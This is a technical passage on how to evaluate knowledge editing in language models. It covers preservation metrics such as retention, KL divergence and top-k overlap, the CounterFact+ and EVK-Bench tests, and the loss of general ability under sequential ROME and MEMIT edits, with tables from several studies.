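None of the three judges all four statements correctly, and each fails in a different pattern. A tester should first run the unedited model on the same statements and score it against the answers that were correct before the edit. If the unedited model gets them wrong, the result for that edit is weak evidence about the editor. The tester can then report consistency separately for edits where the unedited model judged all four statements correctly.

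No direct reply to the negation results seems to have appeared by October 2026, but related tests from that year help with the design. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct a choice between the old answer and the target. One version of the test added "uncertain" as a third option. They tested AlphaEdit and two editors that learn to predict weight changes, RLEdit and UltraEdit. The edited models chose the target much less often than their average edit success on the usual tests would suggest. RLEdit made the target considerably more probable than the old answer on the edit prompt, but that preference didn't carry over to the multiple-choice question.

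The researchers interpret this as evidence that editing changes what the model writes without replacing what it believes. Another explanation is that the model sees the old answer next to the new one in the question. Xie and colleagues showed that mentioning the old answer can be enough to make an edited model return to it. The study also reports the usual scores for the unedited model. In free generation, the model gave the exact target on 18.1% of edit prompts before editing and 78.0% after AlphaEdit.

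Scoring free-text answers to contrast items requires a rule for answers that contradict themselves. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) gives a judge model instructions for detecting answers that assert the target, explicitly deny it and never return to it. An answer that wavers but ends with the target doesn't count as this error, and neither does one that repeats itself without a denial. If the target is "English", the answer "English. No, that is incorrect, it was French" would count as this error, although a string search for "English" would mark it correct.

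## How is the preservation of unrelated facts measured?

Contrast sets and ripple tests cover facts close to the edited one. Almost all other facts are outside the edit scope, so an edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue should not change the model's answers about them. A tester can check whether the answers to unrelated questions are correct after the edit, or whether they are the same as before it. These checks can give different results when the unedited model was wrong. The table shows some possible answers to "The mother language of Jean Gabin is", where the correct answer is "French".

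| Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit | Correct after the edit? | Same as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | French | Yes | Yes |
| French | English | No | No |
| Breton | Breton | No | Yes |
| Breton | English | No | No |
| Breton | French | Yes | No |

If the model answers "Breton" both before and after the edit, a correctness score counts an old mistake against the edit. If the output changes from "Breton" to "English", the edit has clearly affected the model's answer about Gabin, but the correctness score doesn't change because both answers are wrong.

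Comparing the edited model's answers with the original model's answers to the same prompts isolates the effect of the edit, because the models are otherwise identical. This holds only if the tester compares probabilities or always takes the most probable word. With random sampling, even an unedited model would sometimes answer the same prompt differently.

Correctness still matters, because a changed answer can be as good as the original or better. A model that answered "French" before the edit and "He spoke French" after it has not lost the fact. Correctness is also the only useful basis for comparing an edited model with a retrained one, since two separately trained models will word many answers differently.

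Retention combines the two checks. It is the share of facts the model knew before the edit that it still gets right afterwards. If *y<sub>q</sub>* is the right answer to question *q*, then

$$\text{Retention}=\frac{\sum_q \mathbf{1}[G(q)=y_q]\,\mathbf{1}[G'(q)=y_q]}{\sum_q \mathbf{1}[G(q)=y_q]}$$

Suppose a model answers 330 of 1,000 questions correctly before an edit. After the edit, it gets 33 of those wrong and 20 others right by luck. Accuracy falls only from 33.0% to 31.7%, but retention is 90% because the model lost a tenth of its original correct answers.

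Recent papers differ in which of the two definitions they use for zsRE. *MetaKE* (2026) compares the edited model's answer with the model's top prediction before the edit, and *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) counts any deviation from the earlier response as a violation. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the dataset's answer instead.

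The unedited model's score usually shows which definition a paper used, because a model compared with its own original output scores 100%. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines preservation on zsRE as matching the model's original output, but it reports a score of 32.0% for the unedited Llama-3. The published figures therefore almost certainly measure agreement with the dataset's answers.

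### Which facts should a tester sample?

No test can cover everything a model knows, so the result depends on which facts are sampled. Testing four kinds of fact helps detect different kinds of damage.

| Kind of fact | Example for the Darrieux edit | Right answer | Damage it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | The native language of Montesquieu is | French | The target spreads to similar subjects |
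| Another fact about the subject | Danielle Darrieux was born in the year | 1917 | The target attaches itself to the name |
| A fact involving the new answer | The mother tongue of Douglas Adams is | English | The model treats "English" differently |
| A random fact the model knew | The Space Needle is in the city of | Seattle | The model has deteriorated in general |

#### Neighbours

CounterFact supplies ten neighbour prompts per edit, but some share a subject and many are reused across edits. The ten for Darrieux cover only eight people, because three are about the politician François Bayrou. The dataset contains 82,650 distinct neighbour prompts for 21,919 records, so each prompt is used in two or three records on average. This repetition is another reason not to count every prompt as an independent result.

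All ten neighbours also have the same right answer, "French", so a damaged model that answered "French" for everyone would pass them all. Adding a few people with other mother tongues, such as Dostoevsky, would expose that error.

#### Other facts about the subject

Neighbour prompts also miss most of the damage to the edited subject itself, as the EVOKE results showed. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for 1,683 single edits to GPT-J. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right answer was more probable than the edit's target.

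| Method | Neighbours | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| ROME | 79.5 | 11.9 |
| MEMIT | 82.5 | 17.4 |
| PMET | 81.5 | 27.7 |

Tests on neighbours alone showed no damage from MEMIT. On other facts about the edited subject, models edited with ROME gave the edit's target an average probability of 48.4% and the right answer only 3.3%. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, for example, such a model might answer "New York" when asked what colour the tower is.

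Wang and colleagues traced much of this error to some attention heads in the middle and upper layers. After an edit, these heads attend too strongly to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME writes the new fact. When the researchers restored the original attention weights across ten layers, the average probability of the wrong target fell by 54% on one test and by 90% on the other.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports RippleEdits results for 100 single edits to popular subjects. Edited versions of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 scored between 41% and 65% on other relations of the edited subject. Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, scored between 51% and 73%.

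The same models scored 100% on the RippleEdits preservation criterion, but that covers only other valid answers to the edited relation.

#### Facts involving the new answer

CounterFact lists prompts about subjects for whom the new answer is already true. For the Darrieux edit, these subjects include J. R. R. Tolkien, George Orwell and Meryl Streep. A correctness score is almost useless on these prompts, because an edit that makes "English" more probable everywhere will raise it. Comparing output probabilities before and after the edit can detect the shift. Prompts that mention the new answer without asking for it, such as "The English alphabet begins with the letter", are also useful.

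#### Random facts

Random facts are a weak test of a single edit. On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that unconstrained fine-tuning lowered accuracy on random zsRE facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. The same method lowered the score on CounterFact's neighbours from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two datasets use different edits and scoring rules, but a tester who checked only the random facts would still think fine-tuning was nearly harmless.

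Random facts are more useful after many edits, when a model may be failing on all subjects. To measure retention, a tester should use only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in each of two or three wordings. The other questions can still be used to measure whether the model's answers change.

### What happens when the edited fact comes first?

Users may ask about an unrelated subject just after discussing the edited one. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test for this situation, CounterFact+, which places the edited fact before each neighbour prompt. For example, the model is given "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still "French".

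The researchers made single edits to three models: GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-J ranked the right answer above the edit's target. The last column is the unedited model's CounterFact+ score minus each edited model's.

| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Loss due to the edit on CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83 | 63 | – |
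| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 9 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 23 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 30 |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words that appeared recently in their input. Measured against that baseline, the edit accounts for about 30 points of ROME's 46-point fall. The original neighbour test had put ROME's damage at only 4 points.

The extra sentence also changed which method scored best. MEMIT led on CounterFact, but constrained fine-tuning led on CounterFact+. Its advantage may come partly from making weaker edits, since it reached only 47.9% on paraphrases with GPT-J in the ROME experiments, compared with 99.1% for ROME.

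Wang and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on GPT-J and got 62.0% without an edit, 30.4% after ROME and 30.6% after MEMIT. The damage is reproducible, but its cause is less clear because the added sentence contains both the subject's name and the target. A sentence such as "Danielle Darrieux appeared in many films" would test the effect of the name alone. If it still lowered the edited model's score much more than the unedited model's, copying the word "English" could not explain the difference.

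This study tested CounterFact+ on no model larger than GPT-J, and the benchmark's prompts are single sentences instead of real conversations. Larger edited models showed signs of doing better, but larger unedited models did better too.

### How can a score detect smaller changes?

So far, nearly every score has been a pass or a fail. Suppose an edit changes the model's probabilities for the word after "The native language of Montesquieu is" as follows:

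| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| English | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| All other words | 0.35 | 0.25 |

This edit passes the two-candidate comparison because "French" is still more probable than "English". But "French" was twelve times as probable before the edit, and now the two are almost equally likely. If answers are sampled, "English" would come up 35% of the time instead of 5%.

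Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If *P*(*w*) is the probability of word *w* before the edit and *P′*(*w*) is its probability afterwards,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\parallel P')=\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. For the example,

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.35}+0.35\ln\frac{0.35}{0.25}=0.243-0.097+0.118\approx 0.26$$

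The unit is the nat because the calculation uses the natural logarithm. A divergence of 0.26 nats means that the unedited model gives the words it would produce, on average, about 1.3 times the probability that the edited model gives them (*e*<sup>0.26</sup> ≈ 1.3). The calculation treats all other words as one group. If the edit also shifted probability among those words, the full divergence would be higher.

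Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result to 0.43 nats, because the rise of "English" then gets a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.05. Published values are therefore comparable only if they use the same order. They can also differ in scale. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report values of around 0.00001, while later studies report values between 0.01 and 5. Ratios within a study are still informative. On GPT-J, adding the edited fact to the prompt multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but by only 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning.

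Top-*k* overlap is easier to interpret. If *S<sub>k</sub>* is the set of the *k* most probable next tokens before the edit and *S′<sub>k</sub>* is the set afterwards,

$$\text{Overlap}_k=\frac{|S_k\cap S'_k|}{k}$$

Top-1 overlap, averaged over many prompts, is just the share of prompts on which the most probable token stayed the same.

The choice of *k* can hide a change. Suppose that in the example "the" falls from 0.14 to 0.10, "Occitan" falls from 0.07 to 0.05, and every word outside the top four is much less likely. Top-1 overlap is 100% because "French" is still first. Top-2 overlap is 50% because "English" has replaced "the". Top-4 overlap is 100% because the top four words are the same and the measure ignores their order. KL divergence is above zero whenever the probabilities change, even if the ranking doesn't, so it makes sense to report it alongside top-*k* overlap.

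### Are the usual preservation scores sensitive enough?

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues compared the usual scores with these measures of change. They first checked whether a model could answer the standard test questions correctly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 preservation questions from each dataset, and GPT-5-nano judged whether each answer agreed with the dataset's.

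Only 33% of the answers agreed on zsRE, and 51% on CounterFact. For the other questions, the test checks whether an edit preserved knowledge that the model didn't have. The usual scores barely reveal this problem. Under teacher forcing, the unedited model scored 40.6% on the zsRE questions it knew, only three points more than on the questions it didn't know. On CounterFact, it passed the two-candidate comparison for 97.6% of the questions it knew, but also for 81.2% of those it didn't.

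#### Turning the preservation penalty up and down

The main experiment varied λ, which sets the penalty for disturbing other keys in the locate-then-edit objective. For each of five values of λ, the researchers used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 in one batch. If a preservation score works, it should fall as the penalty gets weaker. All figures except KL divergence are in percent.

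| Penalty λ | Two-candidate comparison | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

Weakening the penalty by a factor of 10,000 lowered the comparison score from 89.7% to 87.1% and top-1 overlap from 95.4% to 74.1%. At the usual setting, a paper that included only the comparison score could show a loss of 1.6 points, even though the most probable next token had changed on almost a quarter of the prompts.

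Liu and colleagues also conclude that the usual scores correlate weakly with the strength of the preservation penalty. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of settings that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for unrelated rankings. In this experiment, KL divergence and top-*k* overlap both reached 1.00. The two-candidate comparison reached 0.87, which means that it put only one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, so its weakness here is the narrow range of its scores rather than how it ranks the settings.

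That weakness also depends on the model. Over the same range of penalties, the comparison score fell from 85.5% to 68.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 77.8% to 68.4% on GPT-2 XL. A tester using Qwen would have seen the damage without any new measure.

On zsRE with the usual penalty, Llama-3's standard score, computed under teacher forcing, rose from 38.5% before the edits to 43.4% afterwards, even though top-1 overlap was only 43.6%, meaning that the model's first token changed on more than half of the prompts. The published correlation of 0.60 ignores the sign, so it doesn't show that the score mostly rose as the disturbance grew.

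The 2,000 edits with short answers probably taught the model to begin with the answer, which would also explain why exact matches with the dataset's answers rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. If so, much of the drop in top-1 overlap reflects a new style of answering rather than lost facts. Top-1 overlap measures whether an edit changed the model's behaviour, so judging whether the change did harm requires checking the answers for correctness.

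#### Do the measures rank editors consistently?

The researchers then compared ten editing methods on Llama-3, and nine of them on the other two models. They reasoned that a method that protects unrelated facts on one dataset should also protect them on another, so a good measure should rank the methods similarly on both. The table gives Kendall's τ between the CounterFact and zsRE rankings.

| Model | Exact match | Comparison or teacher forcing | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
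|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | −0.09 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.43 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The measures of change are much more consistent on all three models, though top-1 overlap is mediocre on GPT-2 XL. Part of this contrast is unfair because the second column of results compares a two-candidate ranking on CounterFact with a teacher-forcing ranking on zsRE, whereas KL divergence and top-1 overlap use the same rule on both datasets. Exact match also uses the same rule on both and is still inconsistent, which supports the researchers' conclusion. But its zsRE scores are so low that small chance differences can change the methods' ranking.

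On CounterFact with Llama-3, MEMIT, NAMET, PRUNE and RECT also had nearly the same top-1 overlap (76.8% or 76.9%), so their order means little. WISE preserved the first token on 97.7% of prompts, but its edit success was only 18.0%. An editor that does nothing would score 100% on preservation, so preservation and edit success should be reported together.

The new measures show a difference between AlphaEdit and MEMIT that the comparison misses. The two methods scored 87.2% and 87.7% on the comparison, but their top-1 overlaps were 71.2% and 76.8%. AlphaEdit did worse here but had protected neighbours better than MEMIT in the sequential test with the same number of edits, so the ranking may depend on whether the edits are made one after another or all at once.

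#### The measures read only one token

The study's most serious limit is that it measures change only in the first token after the prompt. For "The native language of Montesquieu is", that token may well be the answer. But a chat model asked "What was Montesquieu's native language?" might begin with "Montesquieu's". If its full answer changes from "Montesquieu's native language was French" to "Montesquieu's native language was English", the first token is the same and the measures could miss the error completely. They can also exaggerate change, because going from "French" to "The answer is French" counts as a failure on top-1 overlap.

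One remedy is to extend KL divergence over the whole answer. The unedited model writes an answer *y* with *T* tokens, and both models then read it token by token:

$$D_{\text{answer}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\parallel P'(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *y*<sub><*t*</sub> means the tokens before position *t*. In the Montesquieu example, the divergence would be small until the last word, where the edited model predicts "English". The average of this sum over many answers sampled from the unedited model equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete answers. As in teacher forcing, both models receive the earlier tokens of the answer, but the sum compares their predictions with each other, so positions where the predictions match add nothing.

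The study is also limited to three models with at most 8 billion parameters, and its main comparisons use batches of 2,000 edits. Liu and colleagues judge their measures partly by how closely they follow the preservation penalty. That penalty limits changes inside the model, so a measure of changed output would naturally track it closely. The agreement shows that the measures detect disturbance, but not that users would notice the disturbance.

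### Can a test go beyond written questions?

All these tests use a finite list of prompts, so they can miss damage that an edit does on other inputs. EVK-Bench, the benchmark from *Beyond Local Edits*, tries to cover more inputs without requiring new questions. It adds random noise to the embeddings of CounterFact prompts, which are the vectors that the model first assigns to the prompts' tokens. The noise for each number in a vector comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, and it is added to the subject's name, the words for the relation, or the whole prompt. The benchmark has three noisy versions of each of 2,000 prompts, for a total of 6,000 test points.

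Such a point has no right answer, so only change can be measured. The benchmark feeds the same noisy input to the model before and after editing and takes the internal vector at the last token, *h* before the edit and *h′* after it. The score, called embedding stability, is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

$$\text{Embedding stability}=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

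A second score, text stability, does the same with 5,000 ordinary CounterFact prompts. These are probably the ones CounterFact lists under "attribute prompts", whose answer is the edit's target, although Liu, Chen and colleagues describe them as having no definite answers. If so, text stability tests facts involving the new answer.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits. EVK-Edit, the researchers' own method, is AlphaEdit with an added penalty for changing the model's output at noisy points. All scores are multiplied by 100.

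| Method | CounterFact neighbours | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| EVK-Edit | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

MEMIT scores slightly higher than AlphaEdit on embedding stability, but AlphaEdit scores higher on both tests with real text. EVK-Edit's lead on embedding stability is not independent evidence that it preserves unrelated facts, because its training penalises changes at the same kind of point that the metric measures.

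#### Do the noisy points correspond to real questions?

The researchers acknowledge that their points need not correspond to facts expressed in text, and the size of the noise suggests that many do not correspond to any question. Meng and colleagues disrupted GPT-J's recall in causal tracing with noise of 0.025, about three times the usual spread of its embeddings. EVK-Bench uses 0.3, which is twelve times as large. This much noise probably makes the name unrecognizable, so the input is closer to "The mother tongue of [noise] is" than to a question about a similar actress.

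Liu, Chen and colleagues plotted the noisy points and found that they occupy different regions from the neighbour prompts. They take this as a sign of broader coverage, but it is equally consistent with the points no longer corresponding to meaningful text.

Experiments with EVK-Edit offer some evidence that points made with less noise, which stay closer to real embeddings, are more relevant to real facts. On Llama-3, the method scored 80.3% on CounterFact neighbours when it trained with noise of 0.1, 78.3% with 0.3 and 77.7% with 0.5. Plain AlphaEdit scored 77.2%, so almost all of the benefit had disappeared at 0.5. The differences are small, however, and the settings were not otherwise identical to those of the main comparison.

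The benchmark would be easier to interpret if the tester first ran the unedited model on each noisy version of the Darrieux prompt and checked whether it still gives most of the probability to names of languages. If it does, the noisy prompt still works as a question about someone's mother tongue, and a change after the edit is a reason to look for damage with written prompts. If the unedited model gives the probability to unrelated words, a change after the edit is weak evidence about what the model knows.

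## How are losses in general ability and safety behaviour measured?

Preservation tests usually require only a word or two about a fact. An edited model can pass them and still lose the ability to follow a calculation or write a coherent paragraph. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama-2-7B. In the problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third, which makes 366 in total. The unedited model answered correctly. After 50 MEMIT edits, the model left out the first month and answered 306. After 100, it stopped at 126, the figure for the third month. With ROME, it answered 9 after 50 edits and wrote "4. 4. 4." repeatedly after 100.

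### How does a change to one fact reach everything else?

A locate-then-edit method changes a matrix that holds more than facts. The model applies this matrix to every token, whether it is recalling an actress's mother tongue or adding two numbers. An edit therefore shifts the matrix's output at least slightly for almost every input, as the theory of interference described earlier implies.

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured this shift in small models that they had trained on invented facts. A ROME edit adds σ*uv*<sup>⊤</sup> to the matrix, where σ is a number and *u* and *v* are vectors of length 1. It therefore shifts the output for input *k* by σ*v*<sup>⊤</sup>*k* in the direction *u*. In a model with 6 layers, the average shift was 19.2 for other facts about the edited subject and 3.8 for facts about other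 subjects with the same relation. With 24 layers, the two figures were much closer, at 7.3 and 5.7. The 24-layer model still gave its original answer to 99% of the questions about other subjects, so an edit can disturb a layer's output for a wide range of inputs while changing few short answers.

The researchers also compared subjects with many and few connections to other entities. In data where a few subjects have most of the connections, as in the real world, editing those subjects did more damage, so it is worth including some famous subjects among the test edits.

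A small change to the weights usually does little harm, but changes accumulate under sequential editing. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, measured this for ROME on GPT-2 XL. After one edit, 10% of the entries in the weight matrix had changed by more than 17% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 52% had.

In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) tracked the norm (overall size) of the edited weights in Llama-2-7B. The table lists their norms beside the scores that Li, Liu and colleagues measured for the same model and methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The norms and scores come from separate runs, so the rows match only approximately.

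| Edits | ROME, norm | ROME, MMLU (%) | MEMIT, norm | MEMIT, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.1 | 45.9 | 116.6 | 45.9 |
| 10 | 118.3 | 45.7 | 116.9 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 142.6 | 27.0 | 118.3 | 45.7 |
| 100 | 269.5 | 0.1 | 121.7 | 44.3 |
| 500 | – | – | 6,307.3 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 9,291.1 | 0.0 |

With ROME, a 22% increase in the norm coincided with an MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing. With MEMIT, the norm grew by 4% over 100 edits and reached 54 times its original size by 500. A score of zero is far below guessing, which suggests that the model had stopped producing valid answers.

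In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) propose an explanation for the forgetting. A transformer's layers are trained to work together, but editing changes one layer and leaves the others as they were. After enough edits, the edited layer's output differs so much from the original that the later layers can no longer use it.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports the idea that the size of the change causes some of the harm. Their method, RECT, keeps the 40% of an update's entries that have the largest relative change and sets the rest to zero. On GPT-2 XL, this preserved summarisation and question answering better than the full update did, while keeping over 94% of the full update's success on edits and paraphrases. It did not solve the problem for sentiment analysis.

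Preservation scores can be high even when an edit has severely damaged the model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit to GPT-2 XL that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The preservation score was perfect, but accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 70.8% to 54.6%. Another edit moved the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto. Its preservation score was zero, yet PIQA accuracy stayed at 70.8%. The preservation test had sampled too few questions to represent what the model could still do.

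### What has to stay the same between the two runs?

To measure a loss of ability, a tester runs the same benchmark on the model before and after editing. The benchmark version, instructions, worked examples, chat template, length limit, decoding rule and scorer must stay the same. Published set-ups differ on these points. Li and colleagues put five worked examples before each MMLU question and eight before each question from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Gu and colleagues gave no examples, so their GSM8K scores can't serve as a baseline for Li and colleagues' study.

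Running the unedited model twice is an easy way to measure how much the set-up itself varies. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, the two scores should be almost identical.

The baseline must also come from the same model that was edited. Li and colleagues report that the unedited Llama-2-7B-chat solves 20.3% of GSM8K problems and that one ROME edit reduces this to 15.3%. But they also report 15.3% for the base Llama-2-7B after one ROME edit, and the other scores in those two rows of their table are nearly identical. After one MEMIT edit, the chat model scored 20.9%. The ROME figures for the chat model therefore probably belong to the base model, in which case the five-point loss is an error in the table.

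For sequential editing, a tester also needs results from several points in the sequence. Regular tests can locate the point where protection fails, which a single test at the end cannot. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes a design that tests models after every 1,000 edits, up to 10,000. The original AlphaEdit experiments went up to 3,000 edits.

#### Choosing the tasks

A useful selection covers abilities that need different kinds of output:

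| Ability | Possible task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | Share of correct options |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks | Share of correct answers |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | Whether the final number is right |
| Reading | SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable | Word overlap with the reference answer |
| Code | Short programming problems | Share of programs that pass hidden tests |
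| Long-form writing | Summaries and passages of several paragraphs | Human ratings, or a judge model checked against them |

None of the 2024 and 2025 studies of general ability discussed here tested coding, although Li and colleagues list it among the standard areas of evaluation. Gu, Xu and colleagues included summaries of conversations but scored them by word overlap with a reference summary, which detects contradictions poorly. The long passages that Rosati and colleagues collected are a better guide for designing a writing test.

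The unedited model also has to be good enough at a task for a loss to show. GPT-2 XL solved only 1.4% of GSM8K problems before any edit, so it had almost nothing to lose. On multiple-choice tasks, a tester should compare the score with guessing. If *s* is the score before the edit, *s′* the score after it and *c* the score from guessing, the share of above-chance performance that remains is

$$R=\frac{s'-c}{s-c}$$

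The next table applies this to Llama-2-7B after 107 ordinary CounterFact edits, made one after another with MEMIT. It uses scores from Yang and colleagues, and all figures are percentages.

| Task | Guessing | Before | After | Remaining (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 78.5 | 70.7 | 73 |
| HellaSwag (choose a continuation) | 25 | 57.1 | 47.5 | 70 |
| Four MMLU subjects | 25 | 36.9 | 28.3 | 28 |
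| LAMBADA (predict a passage's last word) | 0 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 72 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 0 | 20.4 | 6.9 | 34 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 0 | 18.6 | 1.2 | 6 |

The raw MMLU and PIQA scores fell by similar amounts, 8.6 and 7.8 points, but the model lost almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing on MMLU and about a quarter on PIQA. It answered almost no Natural Questions items correctly. Testing only on PIQA and HellaSwag would have badly underestimated the damage.

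#### Questions that depend on the edit

Benchmark questions that depend on the edited fact need a separate score. Suppose a film quiz asks which of four actresses grew up speaking French, and the recorded answer is Danielle Darrieux. The Darrieux edit makes that answer wrong, so a model that applies the edit correctly would lose a point. One edit will hardly affect the result, but a model that correctly applies thousands of false CounterFact edits could get a lower general-knowledge score as a result.

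Searching the benchmark for the edited subjects, their other names and the old answers will find most of the questions whose answers the edit changes. A person can then check the matches and correct the recorded answers. The questions with corrected answers show whether the model uses the new fact in ordinary tasks, and the rest show whether it has lost anything else.

Edited models often fail to use a fact that they give correctly in answer to the edit prompt, even when the task needs no reasoning. Gupta and colleagues edited models with questions from zsRE, then tested the same facts by giving the models sentences to complete. After successful edits, the models completed the sentences incorrectly about 70% of the time. For example, GPT-2 XL gave Harvard as Herb Pomeroy's college when asked directly, but completed "Herb Pomeroy attended the college of" with "Oxford University".

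### What did the 2024 studies find?

Gu and colleagues tested four methods with zsRE edits on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. Their eight tasks were maths, summarisation, inference, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, finding names in text and sentiment analysis. KN, which looks for individual neurons linked to a fact and changes them, did the most damage. A single KN edit reduced LLaMA-1's scores to almost zero on every task. With ROME, scores fluctuated but fell as edits accumulated. MEND and MEMIT usually did more damage with larger batches of edits, even when the model received only one batch.

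Gupta and colleagues tracked the decline more closely by applying 1,000 CounterFact edits one at a time to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They repeated this with four random selections of facts. About every 10 edits, they tested the models on sentiment, paraphrase detection, inference and grammatical acceptability, with 200 examples per task. A sample that small is enough to detect a collapse, but not a loss of one or two points.

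With ROME, performance first declined slowly. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit disabled the model. The model lost nearly all the earlier edits, failed every task and could no longer learn new facts. Gupta and colleagues took the edits that had triggered these failures and applied each to a fresh model. Each disabled the fresh model too, so the sudden failures did not depend on the gradual decline before them. These edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit.

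MEMIT lasted longer. In a run of 2,000 edits on GPT-J, the sudden phase began after about 1,400 edits, and the edits that triggered it did no harm when applied to a fresh model. GPT-J kept its scores on the four tasks for most of the run. But GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it collapsed, so a model that still works on most tasks may already be failing at one.

#### Do all abilities decline together?

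In Li and colleagues' results, MEMIT edits seem to affect some abilities more than others, although the paper concludes that editing affects different abilities about equally. The table gives scores in percent before and after 100 CounterFact edits.

| Task | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.9 | 44.3 | 62.3 | 24.6 |
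| CommonsenseQA | 59.2 | 53.7 | 69.5 | 31.8 |
| BBH | 40.0 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 7.7 |
| GSM8K | 14.4 | 9.9 | 40.0 | 1.7 |

Llama-2 lost 3% of its MMLU score but almost a third of its GSM8K score. Mistral lost 61% of its MMLU score and 96% of its GSM8K score. The maths problems in GSM8K may be more sensitive because one mistake can spoil a long solution. If an edit lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, a ten-step solution would succeed 60% of the time instead of 90%. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU would show much less of that change.

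Losses depend on the model as much as on the task. PMET left Llama-2-7B's MMLU score almost unchanged after 1,000 edits, at 45.7%, but reduced Mistral-7B's score to zero after 20. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models produced only empty or random text.

Li, Liu and colleagues also report that editing damages larger models less, but their evidence is weak. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After 10 ROME edits, the two smallest models scored zero on MMLU, but the 1-billion model scored 25.5% and the 12-billion model only 2.6%. The unedited models scored between 24% and 28%, about as well as guessing. The MEMIT results for two of the sizes are also identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

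The claim that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly is uncertain too. After 100 ROME edits, Mistral-7B-Instruct still scored 18.8% on MMLU, while the base model scored zero. After 100 MEMIT edits, the instruction-tuned model scored zero and the base model scored 24.6%.

Llama-2-7B scored zero on all four tasks after 100 GRACE edits, although GRACE left unrelated answers intact in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The two teams may have configured GRACE's retrieval differently. A stored edit that activates for every input would ruin every answer, which could explain the zeros.

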